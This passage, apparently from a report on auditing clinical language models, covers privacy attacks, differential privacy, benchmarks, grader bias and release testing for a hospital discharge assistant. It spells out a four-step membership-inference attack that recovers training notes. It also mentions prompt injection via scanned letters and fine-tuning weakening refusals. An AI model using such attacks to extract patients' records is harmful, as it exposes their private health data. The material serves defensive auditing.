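| The same, plus the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and part of the medication list | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The last row contains roughly the information in an appointment reminder, which a relative or a billing clerk could know. With that information, the AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, and 95.9% of the outputs copied at least one passage from the patient's notes. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.8 different notes, although the prompt described only one visit.

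The experiment shows that a severe leak is possible but does not measure how often hospital tools would leak. The researchers trained on identifiable notes, chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and tested the model without the later training that turns it into an assistant. The accuracy figures cover only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. Nearly half of the patients in the HIV test had HIV, compared with 0.9% of the training patients. False alarms too rare to appear among about a hundred controls could still outnumber true cases in an ordinary population.

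Exact matching can also exaggerate a leak. In the appointment test, 36% of the copied tokens were template text, and 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes. But repetition within one patient's notes makes leaks worse. Doctors often copy an old note into a new one, and 37.5% of the passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes.

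Deleting exact duplicates before training would not prevent memorisation of repeated text. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a slightly altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one, and that standard deduplication leaves such copies in place. A hospital preparing notes for training should therefore also look for near-copies, such as a social history in which each doctor has changed a word or two.

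### How well attackers can tell who was in the training data

Results on membership inference range from almost no leakage to a serious leak. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about hospital records, on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from outside it. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attack based on how well the model predicted each answer had a true positive rate of 1.46%, barely above the 1% expected from guessing. Rewording the questions and answers, as an attacker without the original text would have to do, gave 1.59%. They call the work exploratory and did not try attacks that train comparison models or inspect the weights.

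Whether an audit detects a leak can depend on which attack it uses. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) compares several attacks on the same Llama 3.2 model after fine-tuning on medical instructions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the strongest of the standard attacks identified 41% of the training examples. The weakest identified only 1%, so an auditor who ran only that attack would have reported no leak. When the same base model was fine-tuned on a different healthcare data set, none of those attacks identified more than 3.4%.

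Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, designed an attack around the words a model finds hardest to predict, since ordinary medical knowledge explains the easy ones. It works in four steps:

1. Run the text through the fine-tuned model and through the original model it came from.
2. Pick out the tokens to which the fine-tuned model gives the lowest probability.
3. Count how many of them the fine-tuned model predicts better than the original does.
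4. Guess that the text was in the training data if that share is high.

On a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a public set of clinical notes, the attack had a true positive rate of 42.5% at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 31.5% for the simple prediction score. On synthetic notes it reached only 8.2%. The attacker needs the probability of each token and a suitable comparison model, so a hospital can block this attack by keeping the weights private and returning only finished text.

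### Models trained on coded health records

Some health models learn from sequences of codes for diagnoses, medicines and test results instead of written notes. They continue a patient's history much as a language model continues a sentence, which makes it especially hard to tell memorised records from medical prediction. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, give the example of tuberculosis in a 36-year-old. A model should suggest it for a patient with weight loss and a cough, but not for one with high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient's training record contained tuberculosis.

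EHRMamba2, a model trained on the MIMIC-IV research database, never passed the researchers' threshold for revealing a sensitive diagnosis when given only demographic details. Given the first 50 codes of a patient's record, it passed the threshold for 202 mental health cases, but many such predictions could be sound inferences. One prompt contained a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is a reasonable clue to HIV. Another described a 48-year-old with a history of falls and gave no obvious clue to alcohol misuse, but the model predicted it in 31% of its continuations.

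The researchers changed the patient's age and kept everything else the same to separate the two explanations. A prediction that holds at nearby ages probably reflects a general pattern, while one that appears only at the true age probably means the model has memorised the patient. This is a sensible check, but disease risk also changes with age, so a gradual decline does not show which explanation is right. Patients over 85, such as the 91-year-old vet, make up about 5% of the database and need separate attention because there are few people to confuse them with.

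In a November 2026 study, *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues trained a model on the coded records of 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV. They also trained a matching model on patient records that each ended with a random label, A or B. Medical knowledge doesn't help predict a random label, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have retained something about that patient.

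The label test showed a weak trace, with an AUROC of 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for others. The two tests on clinical content showed less. Given up to 400 tokens of a record, the original model continued it 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurately for training patients than for others. When the researchers supplied just enough of a record to make it unique, the model produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for training patients who had one, and in 16.8% for comparable patients outside the training data.

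The team also checked that the label test could detect a leak. They deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, and it recovered nearly every label. Without this check, a weak result could mean that the test was broken. The depression test was not checked this way, and Stibbe and colleagues acknowledge that its short prompts and limited output could miss a diagnosis that appears late in a long record.

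### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a model during training, whereas filters and access limits hide what the model has already memorised. In the usual method, the software works out at each training step how each record would shift the weights, reduces any shift above a fixed size to that size, and adds random noise to the total. The number ε (epsilon) expresses how much influence a single record can still have, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. A second number, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail.

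Formally, let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ by one record. For any set S of possible results, differential privacy requires

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

This gives a direct limit on membership inference. Let S be every result that would lead an attacker to say "the vet's note was in the training data". If her note was there, the probability on the left is the true positive rate. If it was not, the probability on the right is the false positive rate. Therefore

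TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The limit holds for every attack, including those not yet invented, but it is useful only when ε is small. The table shows the limit at an FPR of 1% with a negligible δ, alongside the F1 scores that Dufour and Duncan (2025) measured in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*. They trained models on 44,778 discharge summaries to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes. F1 accounts for both missed and wrong codes, and a perfect score is 1.

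| ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Best F1 with that ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | Not tested |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.29 |
| 6 | No cap | 0.33 |
| 8 | No cap | Not tested |
| No differential privacy | No cap | 0.52 |

The formula stops limiting the TPR once ε reaches about 4.6, and at ε = 8 it allows a TPR of 2,981%. The settings that gave a meaningful guarantee roughly halved the model's score, and the most accurate private model had no useful guarantee at this FPR. To produce that model, Dufour and Duncan trained two larger private models and used their output to train a smaller one. This took 38 to 49 hours, compared with three hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

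The formula describes the worst case, and real attacks usually succeed much less. Dufour and Duncan's attack had an AUROC of about 0.5 against every private model, including those with ε = 6. But it reached only 0.565 against the unprotected model, so it was too weak to reveal much about the difference between the models.

The loss of quality from differential privacy also depends on the task. *PrivMedChat* (2026) tested differential privacy in a medical chatbot at values of ε from 1 to 7, and the similarity between the chatbot's answers and reference answers hardly changed. After an extra stage of training on feedback, the private version with ε = 7 had a better overall score than ordinary fine-tuning (2.86 against 2.40). On biomedical questions, however, the private models tended towards the most common answer. The noise added for privacy tends to affect rare cases first, which is a concern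 for discharge summaries, where a rare detail can be important.

An auditor should also ask what counts as one record. Standard training counts each document as one record, so a patient with several notes gets weaker protection. With three notes, the effective ε triples, so a cap of 2.7% at ε = 1 rises to about 20%. To protect the vet as a person, the hospital has to limit the combined influence of all her notes.

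### De-identified notes and deleted records

The experiments on identifiable notes probably overstate the risk for hospitals that remove identifiers before training. But Ronaghi and colleagues, citing work that includes a 2026 critique of Safe Harbor in the age of language models, point out that occupation, place, family relationships and the order of events can still expose a patient after explicit identifiers are removed. Removal tools also perform unequally across demographic groups.

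Language models reduce the work needed to re-identify patients from de-identified notes. Previously, someone had to read each note, infer the patient's likely age, region and job, and search for a match. A model can do the reading and inference for thousands of notes. A hospital can test its own notes by giving a model a de-identified sample and a list of candidates that includes people who are not in the sample, then counting correct and false matches.

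Deleting a patient's file does not change the weights of a model already trained on it, and further training on other data does not reliably erase the record either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a medical model on exam questions and then tested whether it could still reproduce clinical guidelines from its earlier training. Of the guideline passages that the model could reproduce before or after fine-tuning, it could reproduce 62% to 87% at both points, depending on the length of the prompt.

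Retraining without the vet's records works only if the hospital finds every copy, since deleting one discharge summary achieves little if four later notes repeat it. Unlearning is quicker and trains the model to perform worse on the chosen records. An auditor can check the result by comparing the model's predictions on the vet's notes with its predictions on notes from similar patients who were never in the training data. The model should do about equally well on both. If it does much worse on hers, the gap is a sign that somebody removed her records.

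### What fine-tuning can do to safe behaviour

Suppliers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training. When a hospital then fine-tunes the model to write discharge summaries, the new training rewards only resemblance to the hospital's notes. It also adjusts many of the same weights, so it can accidentally weaken the refusals.

Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent comparison of medical models on this point in *SafeMed-R1*. They gave models harmful medical requests and had three language models score the answers, where lower scores meant safer answers. They also tested the models on safe clinical practice and Chinese medical exams.

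| Model | Exam average | Harm score (lower is safer) | Safe-practice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (general) | 68.7% | 1.34 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (trained further for reasoning) | 70.3% | 1.53 | 55.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B (medical) | 61.1% | 1.58 | 49.3 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 53.8% | 1.48 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B (general) | 77.7% | 1.33 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-32B after fine-tuning by Ding and colleagues | 78.3% | 1.18 | 78.7 |
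| SafeMed-R1, the same model after safety training | 79.6% | 1.10 | 81.3 |

DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen did better on the exams than the general Qwen2.5 model but worse on both safety measures. HuatuoGPT and Lingshu also had worse safety scores than the general Qwen models. These comparisons fit the idea that further training makes models less safe, but they do not prove it, because the table does not include the exact model each one was built from. Baichuan-M2, also a medical model, had a harm score of 1.15, so medical training does not always make a model less safe.

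Only the last three rows follow one model through successive stages. They show that fine-tuning can improve safety if the training data include safety cases. After the first stage, Qwen3's accuracy rose on six of the eight exam sets and fell by less than one point on the other two, the pharmacist and nurse exams.

Overtraining can do more general damage. Li and colleagues found that PMC-LLaMA, a published medical model, copied 30-token passages from its exam training data in 18.2% of outputs, compared with 3.0% for a version they trained themselves on the same questions. The published model also failed to follow other instructions and produced repetitive or invented text. A hospital could miss these problems if it tested such a model only on the task it was trained for, so the fixed set of cases it reruns after each change should also include harmful requests and unrelated clinical tasks.

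### Training that leaves a checkable trail

Tests on a finished model cannot show where a fault came from, so an auditor needs records of its training. SafeMed-R1 kept such records for each training question and its worked answer. They include clinicians' scores from 0 to 2 on medical accuracy, reasoning, completeness, terminology and clinical value, along with their edits and the decisions on disputed items. As a further check, another model tried each question up to five times, and the 6.4% it never answered correctly went to an expert panel. SafeMed-R1 retained 311,088 of 362,130 candidate items.

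With such a file, an auditor who finds a dangerous dosing answer can look for the training items on that drug and see who approved them, but cannot see which items influenced the answer. The workload raises doubts about how closely the clinicians read the items. At least two clinicians approved every item that the team kept, and 160 physicians did the work in two months, which is roughly 90 approvals per physician per working day. Many of the physicians were junior residents. The team also built the safe-practice test itself, so the large gain on it is weaker evidence than a gain on an outside test would be.

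A second design checks how a model is built. *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes AMID, in which software agents write and train models that read medical images. The agents cannot approve their own results. A separate reviewer process examines a frozen copy of the code for each attempt and checks the data split, how the score was calculated and the output files. Only attempts that pass can count towards the final choice. The system records each attempt's code version, responsible agent, test procedure and score.

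AMID outperformed the best of three other agent systems on 19 of 20 imaging tasks and tied on the other. The approach would also suit language models, where checking the data split can catch a common mistake. Dufour and Duncan, for example, divided their discharge summaries by hospital admission, so a patient with two admissions could appear in both the training and the test data. Dividing by patient would avoid this. Neither SafeMed-R1 nor AMID came with a privacy test, so a hospital adopting either would still have to run its own attacks.

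### What a passed privacy test supports

An attack may fail because the model is private, but also because the attack was weak, the prompts were too short or the sample was too small. With 100 comparison records, a false positive rate of 1% depends on a single record. Nemecek and colleagues used 10,000, which let them distinguish 146 correct identifications from the 100 they would expect by chance.

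Passing the test supports a limited finding about one version of the model. For the discharge assistant, the finding could read: "Version 3, trained on the notes in list B, returned only text. An attacker who knew a patient's name, date of birth and last visit learned no more about 2,000 training patients than about 2,000 similar patients outside the training data. The same test detected a leak in a deliberately overtrained copy." The finding would no longer apply if the hospital trained the model on new notes, released the weights or started to return token probabilities. It would help answer the legal question of whether the weights are anonymous, but would not settle it.

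## Tests of the finished system before release

A model that doesn't leak its training notes can still leave a blood thinner out of a discharge summary. Tests before release check the finished system for such errors. They range from exam questions, which a developer can run overnight, to trials in which the system writes hidden drafts on a live ward for weeks. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper lists ten elements of testing and five ways to confirm the results in a clinic, but it sets no pass marks, so for now each maker or hospital has to choose its own.

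### Question benchmarks

The best-known medical benchmark, MedQA, uses multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) treats such tests as an early signal because they measure factual recall more than usefulness in a clinic.

Many medical benchmarks no longer distinguish between good models. *InclusionMed* (2026) collected 388 of them and reran eight on the same eight models. On three tests of medical knowledge, the top three models all scored at least 85 out of 100, which the paper counts as saturation, meaning the scores are too close to the ceiling to rank the leaders. Only 104 of the 388 benchmarks came with enough material to be rerun directly.

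High scores may also reflect contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. To reduce this risk, *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses questions written from recent case reports and updates them twice a year. The best of 26 models reached a case accuracy of only 35.7%. These cases are also harder than those in older tests, so the low score does not prove that the older tests leaked. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence of contamination but still concluded that standard multiple-choice scores misstate competence, because models can gain from guessing and from biases in the answer options.

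An exam question contains every fact the model needs, whereas a discharge assistant has to find the facts in weeks of notes. A hospital can use question benchmarks to reject weak models, but a high score is not enough to approve a model.

### Open-ended cases and who grades them

OpenAI's HealthBench tests replies to 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, such as facts that a good reply must include, and another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). *InclusionMed* dropped this test too, because eight models of very different strength got scores that were too similar.

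Changing the grader can move a benchmark score about as much as changing the model. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that rerunning one OpenAI model on HealthBench with a different grader gave a score 6.9 points above the published one, and 11.6 points above it on the hardest questions. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-5 and the older o3 are 7.4 points apart.

Some grader models are also made by the company whose model they grade. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported the company's result that GPT-5.4 beat physicians on a newer test, HealthBench Professional. That test's official grader is GPT-5.4, so the model was probably grading its own answers. In the *InclusionMed* results, two OpenAI models had the best average on the two tests that OpenAI models graded, but trailed Anthropic's and Google's best models on the other three. The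 OpenAI models may reason better, or the graders may give higher scores to the style of their own company's models, and it is not possible to tell which from the scores.

Automatic graders are usually checked against expert labels. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning*, found that three automatic graders matched expert labels on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 judgements. That is good agreement, but a grader that is wrong once in 15 judgements is poorly suited to detecting errors that occur once in 300 summaries. The comparison used only five difficult cases. Of the 108 criteria that the clinicians considered critical, 55 were not met by any of the three models tested.

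A hospital should count the summaries that contain a serious error rather than the share of correct statements, because one missing medicine can harm a patient even if the rest of the summary is correct. The choice of score can make a large difference. PhysicianBench tests an agent on 100 cases in a simulated patient record, with 670 checkpoints in total, and the agent passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. In the *InclusionMed* run, Claude Fable 5.1 failed about 9% of the checkpoints but 38% of the cases.

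Averages also hide gaps between groups. On HealthBench Professional, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 49.5 in internal medicine and 30.0 in psychiatry, while GPT-6 Astra scored 65.0 and 70.2. Some groups barely appear in the benchmarks. Of the 1,034 tasks in the five benchmarks that *InclusionMed* kept, 93% are in English and only seven concern follow-up and monitoring, a large part of what a discharge summary is for.

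### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to make the system fail. The Becker's Physician Leadership article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* notes that about a third of HealthBench Professional comes from physicians who deliberately looked for weaknesses. For the discharge assistant, testers could use a chart with an old medicine list copied forward, two patients with the same surname, or a scanned letter containing an instruction to the model.

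*Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic repair process on 900 adversarial medical prompts. One model wrote an answer, and two others scored it against the American Medical Association's ethical principles and a five-level risk scale. If the answer fell short, the first model rewrote it using their feedback, for up to five rounds. With DeepSeek R1 as the writer, the score for ethical violations fell by 89.1%, and 94.2% of the prompts ended with an acceptable answer.

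The same models guided the rewriting and scored the result, and the rewriting stopped once they passed the answer, so a large improvement was almost guaranteed. Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians still need to check the models' judgements. The risk scale also favours vague answers, because an answer passes only if it gives general information or wellness advice. A correct instruction to use an adrenaline pen would probably fail. The reported counts also contain an error, since the prompts that succeeded in each round add up to all 900, although 52 failed. A fairer test would have clinicians score the first and last answers for usefulness as well as safety, without knowing which was which.

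### Simulated patients and real people

Conversational tools need to be tested in conversation, and a second language model can play the patient cheaply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) compared simulated patients with real people. The study asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine facing a medical scenario at home, such as a sudden severe headache. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. Participants had to name relevant conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

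| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group at choosing an action and did worse at naming conditions. The simulation overestimated how well people would do and failed to predict which scenarios they would find hard. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. Exam scores predicted people's performance no better. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on matching MedQA questions while its users scored below 20%.

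Part of the problem was that people left important information out of their first message, as happened in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data to split the gap into steps. The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases written by doctors, in 83% when patients' own words replaced the doctors', and in 64% over a full conversation. The figure fell to 34% when the person gave the final answer. A better benchmark could capture the first 31 percentage points of that loss, but the last 30 depend on what people do with the advice, so measuring them requires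 a study with people. The split comes from one trial of 2024 models, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

For the discharge assistant, the person in that last step is the doctor who reads the draft.

### Runs on past records

The closest published match to the discharge assistant is a Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026). It tested a GPT-4o-based tool from the record-software company Epic on 292 real hospital stays. Two clinicians rated the generated summary and the doctor's own for each stay without knowing which was which. Both types of summary had a median total score of 14 out of 15.

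The overall scores tied because the generated summaries scored lower for completeness but higher for conciseness, and these differences cancelled out in the total. However, a missing treatment plan matters more than an extra sentence. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the generated ones. They both rejected nine generated summaries (3.1%) and none of the doctors'. At that rate, a doctor would need to fix about 300 drafts for every 10,000 discharges.

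The reviewers found no invented facts, but they did not have the full patient record, so they could not have recognised a plausible invention or noticed every omission. Reviewers who know the patient may find more. Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* describes a pilot in which doctors at a Stanford unit were emailed drafts about their own patients. Of 100 summaries, 25% had omissions, 20% had inaccuracies and 2% had invented content. The doctors judged most of the unedited drafts harmless, and because the tools differ, the pilot is only weak evidence that knowing the patient helps reviewers find errors. Newer models show a similar pattern in ward-round records. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* found 1.45 omissions per record from GPT-5.1 and 0.68 per record from physicians, with about the same rate of invention.

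Mehri and colleagues generated one draft per case with randomness set to zero. If a tool drops a medicine in one run out of five, a single run will miss the fault four times out of five. Repeating each case would show this, though commercial tools may not let a hospital do it. Epic chose the model and kept the exact prompt secret. Because OpenAI has been retiring GPT-4o models, a hospital that buys the tool based on this study may get a different model.

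The study also left out editing. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that resident doctors at NYU Langone, a New York health system, edited a smaller share of AI drafts than of physicians' drafts, but senior doctors then found more errors in the AI drafts. A tool can therefore look efficient because people check its output less.

### Shadow deployment

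Past records can include information that was not available when the patient went home, such as a blood result that came back the next day. Shadow deployment avoids this problem because each hidden draft can use only what the chart holds at the time. It also includes patients whom a retrospective sample can miss. In the Dutch hospital, only 300 of the 1,065 patients discharged that week had a finished letter to compare.

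*AI is already in the theatre of war* describes a shadow test of PEACH, a chatbot that answers questions about care around surgery from a hospital's own protocols. Clinicians made their decisions first, and the team then compared the chatbot's answers with guidelines and expert consensus in 240 real uses. They checked each deviation for possible harm and updated the tool when they found a fault. Accuracy was high, but every update created a new version, so not all 240 uses are evidence about the final one.

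Silent trials differ widely in their terminology and reporting, and formal guidance is missing, according to the scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, so the term a study uses needs checking. For example, *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* uses "shadow-mode" for what was a retrospective comparison on 493 admissions.

Predictions are easier to test in a hidden run than summaries are. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month hidden run at a London children's hospital, in which software predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions. Each prediction could later be checked against the actual length of stay. Testing discharge summaries this way requires someone to compare each draft with the chart.

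### Audits carried out by software

Reviewing drafts by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate release decisions. *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) audits "agent skills", reusable packages of instructions and code that equip an agent for one job, such as a literature search. The audit rejects any skill with a disqualifying fault, such as invented citations or frequent crashes. It scores the rest out of 100, weighting the written package at 40% and trial runs at 60%. Each skill gets one of four verdicts, from production ready to reject. The researchers compared the audit's results for 75 medical research skills with two experts' reviews.

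| Measure | One expert with the other | Audit with the experts' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the score (1 is perfect) | 0.300 | 0.449 |
| Same release decision | 37.3% | 29.3% |
| Decision no more than one level apart | 74.7% | 82.7% |

The audit agreed better on the score but worse on the exact decision. The comparison of scores is biased towards the audit, because the consensus score averages two opinions and so varies less than either one. The experts were only partly independent, since they worked from the audit's own rubric, and one of the "two experts" was two people who rated different skills. AIPOCH, a company where several of the researchers work, publishes both the audit and the skills. On skills for academic writing, the audit tended to give low scores where the experts gave high ones, partly because it penalised ordinary scientific hedging as a sign of AI style. But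 it stopped all 12 skills that the experts rejected, so it could work as a first filter before people decide.

ModelAuditor's answers have been checked better. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes the system, which audits models that classify medical images. Its language-model agents ask where the classifier will be used, choose suitable measures and simulate likely changes, such as different lighting. In an audit of a melanoma classifier meant for smartphone photographs, the system found that modest changes in brightness cut the share of melanomas detected from 59% to 47%. The researchers then tested the classifier on photographs from another source, and its performance fell by over 15%. Retraining on ModelAuditor's advice recovered 15–25% of the performance that models lost in new settings, and an audit cost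 less than 50 cents.

Labelled images from elsewhere confirmed the prediction, so the check did not rely on another model's opinion. A person still needed to read the plain-language report, because it warned that the classifier would miss "every third melanoma" when, by the measured figures, it missed 41% to 53% of them. A hospital could test summaries the same way, by shuffling the order of the notes or removing headings and then checking whether the summary still lists the same medicines.

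### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose a tool makes a serious error in a share p of its summaries. The chance that n independent cases contain no such error is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

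| Cases with no serious error | Rate still plausible | Serious errors at that rate in 10,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% (3/n is too rough here) | 2,800 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Small tests are common. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, from a London hospital group, kept nine cases for its final test. Even if all nine summaries had been perfect, more than a quarter of the system's summaries could still have contained a serious error.

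The rule of three assumes that cases are independent and that reviewers catch every serious error. Five runs on each of 60 patients help measure variation, but they don't count as 300 independent cases. If only 30 of the 300 patients needed an interpreter, the upper limit on the error rate for that group is 10%. If reviewers catch 70% of serious errors, 300 cases with no errors found count as about 210, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.4%. A hospital can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors in some drafts.

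### A release decision for the discharge assistant

The committee should write down its criteria before anyone sees a result, because it is easy to call an error minor once a launch date is near.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Model name and release, instructions, search rules, guardrails and screen design, each with a date |
| Serious error | A wrong or missing allergy, medicine change or urgent follow-up; any detail from another patient |
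| Past records | 300 consecutive discharges; two doctors with the full chart; no serious error |
| Repeated runs | 60 of those cases, five times each; no serious error in any run |
| Adversarial cases | 50 difficult charts; no other patient's details, no new diagnosis |
| Shadow run | Four weeks on one ward, all discharges; no serious error and no failed retrieval that the software does not report |
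| Privacy | Results of the attacks on the fine-tuned weights |

The committee can choose other numbers, and a test that allows no errors can reject a good tool. A tool with a true rate of one serious error in 1,000 would fail the 300-case test about a quarter of the time by chance. If the committee instead reviewed 475 cases and allowed one error, the limit would still be 1%, but the same tool would fail only about 8% of the time. Reviewers should also apply the definition of a serious error to the doctors' own summaries of the same patients. If doctors make serious errors in 2% of their summaries, requiring 1% from the tool's unedited drafts may keep out a tool that would help, although drafts also change how carefully doctors read.

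The assistant should be switched off at once if another patient's details appear in a draft, harm is traced to a summary, or the logs show a model version that differs from the record. The intake form's stopping rule, two omitted medicine changes in a monthly check of 100 drafts, works well for detecting a sharp rise in errors. If the error rate reached 5%, the rule would trigger in 96% of months. At 1% it would trigger in only about a quarter, so the owner should also add up the results over several months.

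After a change, the hospital repeats the tests that the change could affect.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or new fine-tuning | All of them, with privacy attacks if the weights changed |
| New instructions or guardrails | Repeated runs, adversarial cases and 100 new past records |
| New search rules or record software | Charts with known contents, repeated runs and a two-week shadow run |
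| New ward or patient group | Past records and a shadow run from that ward |

When a new model replaces an old one, reviewers should compare the two models' drafts for the same cases and read every case where the new draft is worse. The hospital also needs fresh cases each time, because once staff have adjusted the instructions to fix failures on a fixed set of cases, that set has become training material. A perfect score on it then shows only that the old faults have not returned.

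## Trials and monitoring records from systems in use

Tests before release assess the drafts a system writes, but not whether the tool saves doctors time once they rely on it or whether patients do any better. Randomised trials can answer those questions because they assign the tool by chance, so the groups should be alike in other respects. Monitoring records cover more people for longer and can reveal faults that appear only after launch, but they usually have no comparison group.

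### Four randomised trials

Two trials tested AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. One was at the University of California, Los Angeles (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025) and the other at the University of Wisconsin (Afshar and Baumann, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Kenya, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a tool that comments on a clinician's notes and treatment plan (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* summarises Duke's trial of Scout, its own search tool for patient records.

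| Trial | Design | Main result | System tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | 238 doctors in three groups for two months | Time spent on notes fell 9.5% with one scribe and did not clearly change with the other | Nabla and Microsoft's DAX Copilot, with no model version in the abstract |
| Wisconsin | 66 practitioners who started in three waves, in random order | About 0.36 hours a day less on documentation; no significant rise in professional fulfilment | Abridge, which its supplier could update without notice |
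| Kenya | 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients in 16 clinics | No significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days | GPT-4o, May 2025 release |
| Duke | Clinicians in seven specialties, each working with and without Scout | Tasks took 37.6% less time, and answers were no less accurate | Scout, which runs on OpenAI's GPT models |

The time savings from scribes are small. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* puts the Wisconsin figure at about 22 minutes a day. A reduction in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant after the analysts excluded the most extreme 3% of values. The UCLA doctors used their scribes in only about 30% of visits, so that trial measured the effect of offering a scribe more than that of using one every time. Burnout and workload scores improved in both UCLA scribe groups, including the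 one that had no clear time savings. But the doctors knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have influenced their answers.

Neither trial reports a rate of serious errors in notes. The UCLA doctors said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and they reported one mild adverse event. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the most common errors doctors noticed were omissions and wrong pronouns. In Wisconsin, a language model scored 7,966 notes and gave them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, but the average could be that high even if a few notes were dangerous.

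### The Kenyan trial

The Kenyan trial is the most informative of the four about effects on patients because it followed them after the consultation. Its participants were clinical officers, who train for three years and provide much of the country's primary care. In the group with the tool, GPT-4o read each officer's entries and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Treatment failed if a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians judged each case without knowing the patient's group.

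Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and in 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The effect probably changed direction after adjustment because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for instance, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% of the controls. The researchers sized the trial to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

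The tool improved the records. Reviewers had 71% higher odds of rating the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. However, the trial did not establish that patients recovered better, so better records are weak evidence of better health.

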